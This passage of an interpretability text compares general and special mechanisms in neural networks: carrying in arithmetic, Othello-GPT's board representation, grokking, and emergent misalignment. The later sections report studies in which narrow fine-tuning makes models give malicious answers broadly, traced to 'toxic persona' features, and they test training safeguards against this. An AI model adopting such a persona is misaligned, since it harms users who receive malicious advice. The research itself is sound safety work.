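### Carrying and off-by-one errors

None of these accounts includes the written method taught in schools, with its explicit carry. Sutter and colleagues found a variable in Llama 3.1 8B that passed interchange tests as a carry but that the model barely needed. They could also use the same signal to shift answers by amounts other than 10, which a real carry never does. A useful control for any interchange result is to check whether the same method can also make the variable do something absurd.

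*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports unsuccessful interventions but cautions that failing to find a carry doesn't prove its absence. Small networks can learn one: *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a transformer trained on multiplication that represents the carry explicitly when a space precedes each digit of the answer. The paper describes this as compatible with the heuristics in large models, whose training data did not require them to carry systematically.

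Longer sums make the carry harder to avoid. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer from left to right, so it needs each carry before it has written the digits that produce it. Wen and colleagues propose that it estimates a continuous quantity and rounds it down:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is 1. The hundreds column adds up to 5, so adding the carry gives 6, and the full answer is 651.

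If the estimate is noisy, mistakes should be common when Φ is close to a whole number and rare otherwise. With a hypothetical noise level of 0.05, a value of 1.51 would almost never give the wrong carry, but 1.98 would give it about a third of the time. Wen and colleagues found this pattern in the model's errors, which were typically off by one. They also found that activations in the last layer changed smoothly with Φ.

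On this account, one general mechanism produces both the right answers and the mistakes. The error pattern doesn't prove this, because when Φ is close to a whole number, the carry often depends on digits far to the right. A model that carried step by step but made mistakes on long chains of carries would fail on many of the same sums. The smooth change in the activations, rather than the error pattern, favours a continuous estimate.

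### A network that encodes the Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A single move can change many squares, so a list of moves doesn't directly show the current position.

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on lists of Othello moves to predict the next move, without being told the rules or shown a board. There are far too many possible games to memorise. The paper tested whether the network has a *world model* (an internal representation of the situation behind the text) or relies on surface patterns in the moves.

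*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the evidence for a world model in the network, which has 25 million weights. More than 99% of the moves it predicts are legal. Linear probes can read the state of the board and which discs the last move flipped from the network's activations. When researchers changed the activations along the probes' directions, the network's behaviour changed, so it uses at least some of what the probes detect. Many researchers infer that the network first updates the board and then uses it to find the legal moves.

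Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in linking the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples, and the features were very similar across models. This is good evidence that different networks learn to represent the board, but it doesn't show how any of them computes that representation.

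### Local rules on a shared board

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post, gives the opposing account. Nikankin and colleagues summarise it as finding that the network predicts legal moves by implementing many heuristics. One such heuristic might be "if D4 holds an opponent's disc and E4 holds one of mine, C4 is legal".

Such rules don't rule out a world model, because they need the contents of D4 and E4 as input. The probe and intervention results are about what the network represents, and the heuristics describe how it updates or uses that representation. A network could have one general representation of the board and hundreds of special mechanisms that read it.

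A collection of local rules could even identify the legal moves in every position. A legal move needs a line of one to six opposing discs with the player's own disc at the far end. Counting every direction and length for the 60 squares that are empty at the start gives 960 patterns, and a network with 25 million weights has room for all of them. Nikankin and colleagues make the related point that heuristics are enough for a board game, whereas no single heuristic is likely to cover every answer in arithmetic.

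Finding many narrow neurons therefore doesn't show whether the network would fail on unfamiliar positions, and its mistakes are more informative. If it has learned the patterns separately, it should miss legal moves mostly where the pattern is rare, such as a line of six trapped discs, even when the probes recover the board correctly. If its representation of the board is wrong, it should choose moves that would be legal on the incorrect board the probes recover.

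*MetaOthello* (2026) offers a way to test the two steps separately. It defines a family of games by a starting position, a rule for which moves are legal, and a rule for how a move changes the board, so two games can share one rule and differ in the other. Suppose researchers train a network on two games that differ only in which moves are legal. If the network tracks the board with a general mechanism, the parts that update the board should be interchangeable between the games, and only the parts that choose moves should differ. If it has learned each game as a separate collection of rules, swapping the parts that update the board should disrupt its play.

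## What training reveals about the mechanism a network learned

Tests on a finished network sometimes support a general and a special account equally well. The network's training can then provide further evidence. Researchers look for each mechanism in *checkpoints*, which are copies of the network saved during training. This can show which mechanism appeared first and whether the other replaced it. Researchers can also compare how large the weights have to be for each mechanism. Training usually discourages large weights, which gives an advantage to the mechanism that needs smaller ones. They can also compare how many neurons each mechanism needs, as in the permutation networks.

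### Grokking

In *grokking*, a network memorises its training data and only much later learns the general rule. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, first reported it in networks trained on small mathematical datasets. On modular addition it goes like this:

1. Researchers train the network on some of the possible sums and keep the rest for testing.
2. The network soon gets every training sum right but does badly on the test sums, because it has memorised the answers one by one.
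3. For a long time, neither score changes much.
4. Accuracy on the test sums then climbs to 100%.

After step 2 the network has no mistakes left to correct, so it isn't obvious why it should change at all. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed an answer based on *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights. Training with weight decay minimises

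L = L_answers + α × ½‖θ‖²

Here θ stands for all the weights, ‖θ‖ is their norm (the square root of the sum of their squares), and α sets the strength of the penalty. The first term keeps falling as the logits of the right answers grow, even when every answer is already right. It therefore pushes the weights up while the penalty pushes them down. Varma and colleagues call a circuit *efficient* if it produces large logits from a small norm. If the general circuit is more efficient, training can still lower the loss by strengthening it and weakening the memorising one.

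The delay also requires the general circuit to be slower to learn. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two lookup tables, one correct on all inputs and the other correct only on the training data. Performance on new inputs never improved when they made the general table less efficient, and it improved without delay when they let both tables strengthen equally fast.

Which circuit is more efficient should depend on the size of the training set. A general rule can handle new sums without larger weights, but a memorising circuit has to store each one. In an invented example, the general circuit needs a weight norm of 30 to reach a certain logit, however many sums there are. The memorising circuit needs 20 for 500 sums, 30 for 1,500 and 40 for 3,000. Weight decay then favours memorising below 1,500 sums and the general rule above that. Varma and colleagues call this crossover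 the *critical dataset size*. They derived four predictions from it and tested them mainly on one-layer transformers that add modulo 113.

| Prediction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only memorising gets less efficient as the dataset grows | Train memorising networks on random answers and general ones on large datasets, then compare norms at equal logits | Confirmed, with wide variation between random starting points |
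| A network that has grokked will go back to memorising on a small enough dataset ("ungrokking") | Train on every sum, then continue on part of the same data | Test accuracy dropped sharply to near zero below a certain size |
| The strength of weight decay won't affect that size | Repeat with different strengths | The curves almost coincided |
| Near the critical size, training may end in a mixture ("semi-grokking") | Train 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 of the 12,769 sums | At least six ended with middling test accuracy |

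Ungrokking is the most persuasive of these results. A network that already has a working rule loses it, even though the researchers only remove data and add none that contradicts the rule. Varma and colleagues found the same pattern on other tasks. Semi-grokking is weaker support, because the account also allowed for networks that end up with one circuit or the other.

To confirm that a network contained only the general circuit, researchers checked that the trigonometric part accounted for over 95% of the size of its logits. They could do this because Nanda's group had already worked out the algorithm by studying fully trained networks. Without that work, they could have seen from the training curves that something had changed, but not what it was.

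### What weight decay leaves unexplained

Grokking also occurs without weight decay, which Varma and colleagues call the biggest limitation of their account. They suspect that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, has a similar built-in preference for efficient circuits. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) describes its results as consistent with earlier work that treats weight penalties as a main driver of grokking. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) gives these penalties only a supporting role, because a small network trained on 80% of the sums generalised without weight decay.

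*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports that networks that had generalised stopped doing so after very long training without weight decay, even though the data had not changed. The efficiency account predicts such a loss only when the dataset shrinks.

Weight decay can also change how a network stores information without changing what the network can do. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) reports that switching off weight decay in a bracket-matching network that had already grokked lowered accuracy by only 0.009, so the network could keep its algorithm without the penalty. But the share of variation in nesting depth that a linear probe could explain rose from 0.85 to 0.99. A researcher relying on the linear probe alone might have concluded that continued weight decay was gradually destroying the mechanism.

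Test accuracy is also an unreliable guide to when a network learned a general mechanism, because the mechanism can be well developed before it shows in the network's answers. Nanda's group found that the trigonometric circuit grew smoothly, although test accuracy jumped. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), the circuit became concentrated in fewer neurons during the delay before test accuracy rose.

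### Two mechanisms in one finished network

The general mechanism doesn't always replace the special ones. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on modular addition with up to 80% of the training answers wrong. The largest networks fitted the wrong answers, which a network can do only by memorising them.

Liu and Lu then split each neuron's weights into waves of different frequencies and kept only the strongest frequency. The resulting network answered new sums almost perfectly, even when 80% of the training answers were wrong. The discarded frequencies, run on their own, reproduced many of the memorised errors. The original network had learned the rule, but memorisation masked it in the output.

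Sorting whole neurons into "rule" and "memory" worked less well, because both mechanisms were spread over the same neurons. An analyst who ablated neurons one at a time could easily have reported a single muddled mechanism. A history saying that the network memorised first and learned the rule later would have been accurate, but it would not have shown that both mechanisms were still present.

### A general change from narrow training

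Betley and colleagues took a well-behaved language model and *fine-tuned* it, meaning that they trained it further on a small dataset, which consisted of 6,000 pieces of insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called *emergent misalignment*. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the extent of the misalignment depends on the questions. The rate was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48.

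The model could fit the training data equally well by learning a special behaviour, "write insecure code", or a general one, "act like someone who means harm". Soligo, Turner and colleagues offered an explanation for why it learned the general one. According to the summary in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025), they found that becoming misaligned in general takes a smaller change to the weights than becoming misaligned in one domain, and that the result is more stable. A penalty for drifting away from the original model suppressed the general behaviour, but a little more training without the penalty brought it back.

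In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrow solution by training one model on one dataset of risky financial advice with 29 different learning-rate schedules. Among schedules that fitted the training data equally well, none clearly left the model better behaved elsewhere.

The narrow behaviour is learnable, though, if the data rule out the general one. Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on bad medical advice with various safeguards:

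| Safeguard during training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers to medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| Penalty for drifting from the original model | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| 5% extra examples of good answers on other topics | 1.5% | 52.4% |

The extra examples were good answers chosen because misaligned models assign them a much lower probability than the aligned model does. With these in the training data, the model gave as much bad medical advice as before but almost none of the other malicious answers. Each result comes from a single run, but the three other datasets showed the same pattern.

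The last row is consistent with a special mechanism, but the model might instead have learned the general one plus a switch that turns it on for medical questions. Both would produce the same answers, so only an intervention inside the model could distinguish them.

### What the general mechanism consists of

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked inside OpenAI's GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning:

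1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model's activations.
2. They ran both versions of the model on 44 questions and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
3. They added each feature's direction to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misalignment, and subtracted it from the fine-tuned models to see whether it removed it.
4. They read the texts on which the ten most effective features fired.

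The most effective feature fired on quotations from morally dubious characters, and the team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others represented sarcasm. The researchers suggest that the model learned such characters from its original training text. Strengthening one of them lowers the loss by making the bad advice more probable, but it also strengthens the character's other habits.

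Reinforcement learning also produced broad misalignment in OpenAI's o3-mini. This method gives a model only a score for each answer, which is so little information that the result suggests training drew on something already in the model. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models and traced them to stories about villains and domination.

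The OpenAI team also found that 35 training steps on secure code almost entirely undid the misalignment. Such easy reversal would fit a single general switch, but Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) show in *An Emergent Mirage* that it can be misleading. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad and good financial advice in turn, and 40 good examples seemed to undo the misalignment. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the rapid reversal largely disappeared once they made the lengths similar. They didn't retest GPT-4o, so the OpenAI result may still hold.

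### How general it is, and when it is cheap

A mechanism can apply beyond its training data without applying to every input. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the original model's activations to measure how far each test question was from the training data. The fine-tuned model's answers were less malicious on more distant questions, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They report the best layer for each combination, which makes the correlation look stronger, but the pattern appeared at many layers.

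They also compared the directions that separate misaligned from aligned activations. In one model, the directions learned from medical and financial advice were similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical), but those learned from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Ablating the insecure-code direction in the medical model increased its misalignment. One direction may therefore account for misalignment from many kinds of bad advice, but not from every kind of bad training data.

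How easily a network learns the general solution can depend on the training method. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. When they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, 3.4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When they trained all the weights on the same data, 0.3% were. They argue that LoRA has little capacity and so learns the persona as a shortcut, while full training has enough capacity to learn the narrow task directly. However, full training on bad medical advice did produce broad misalignment.

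Drake and Eberstadt concluded that the size of the weight change didn't explain the difference. A small norm is therefore only one measure of a mechanism's efficiency, and a comparison made with one training method may not hold for another.

### Forming a behaviour and producing it

Nadaf's experiments separate what a model needs in order to learn a behaviour from what it later uses to produce it. From the untouched Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Nadaf extracted a small set of directions that distinguish reckless speakers from careful ones, and then removed them at different times:

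| Directions removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 27.7% |
| Persona directions, throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Random directions, throughout fine-tuning | 27.5% |
| Persona directions, only after fine-tuning | About a third fewer than without removal |

Removing these directions from the finished model left most of the misalignment in place, although the training result alone might suggest that they are the mechanism. Either the model had other ways of producing it by then, or the later intervention was weaker. Nadaf's data fit both explanations.

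When training blocked the general solution, the model stopped giving bad advice even in the domain it was trained on, although blocking that solution should have left it free to learn the narrow one. Bad advice may depend on the persona, or the model may have lost the ability to represent a bad character at all. Drake and Eberstadt got the opposite effect from a related method. When they steered a model away from the persona during training on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 24% to about 50%.

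### Combining training history with interventions

Evidence about which mechanism training favors should be used at the start of an investigation, to judge how likely each mechanism is before testing the network. In an invented example, this evidence makes a general mechanism three times as likely as two special ones. An interchange intervention between two kinds of input then fails, which would happen 5% of the time with a general mechanism and 80% of the time with special ones. The odds in favor of the general mechanism fall to 3 × 0.05 / 0.80, or about 0.19, so the special mechanisms are now about five times as likely.

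For large language models, even three-to-one odds would be hard to justify from efficiency alone. The clear cases come from small networks or short fine-tuning runs. *Omnigrok* (2022) found grokking on images, film reviews and molecules, but usually in a weaker form. Varma and colleagues expect ordinary language modelling to involve many circuits with a wide range of speeds and efficiencies, without the clear gap between memorising and generalising that makes modular addition easy to study.

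A researcher who has access to the training run can combine the two kinds of evidence as follows:

1. Find a separate measure for each proposed mechanism, such as the share of the logits that comes from the trigonometric part. Accuracy can't serve as the measure, because both mechanisms affect it.
2. Where possible, train networks that contain only one of the mechanisms. Compare their costs at the same training loss, with the training method that produced the network in question.
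3. Follow both measures through the checkpoints of several runs, and check whether the older mechanism disappears or merely stops showing in the output.
4. Change whatever is supposed to favour one mechanism, such as the size of the dataset, and see whether the balance shifts as predicted.
5. In the finished network, ablate each mechanism alone and then both together, and run interchange interventions between the kinds of input. If these results conflict with the training history, they should decide what the network does now, provided that the interventions pass their own controls.
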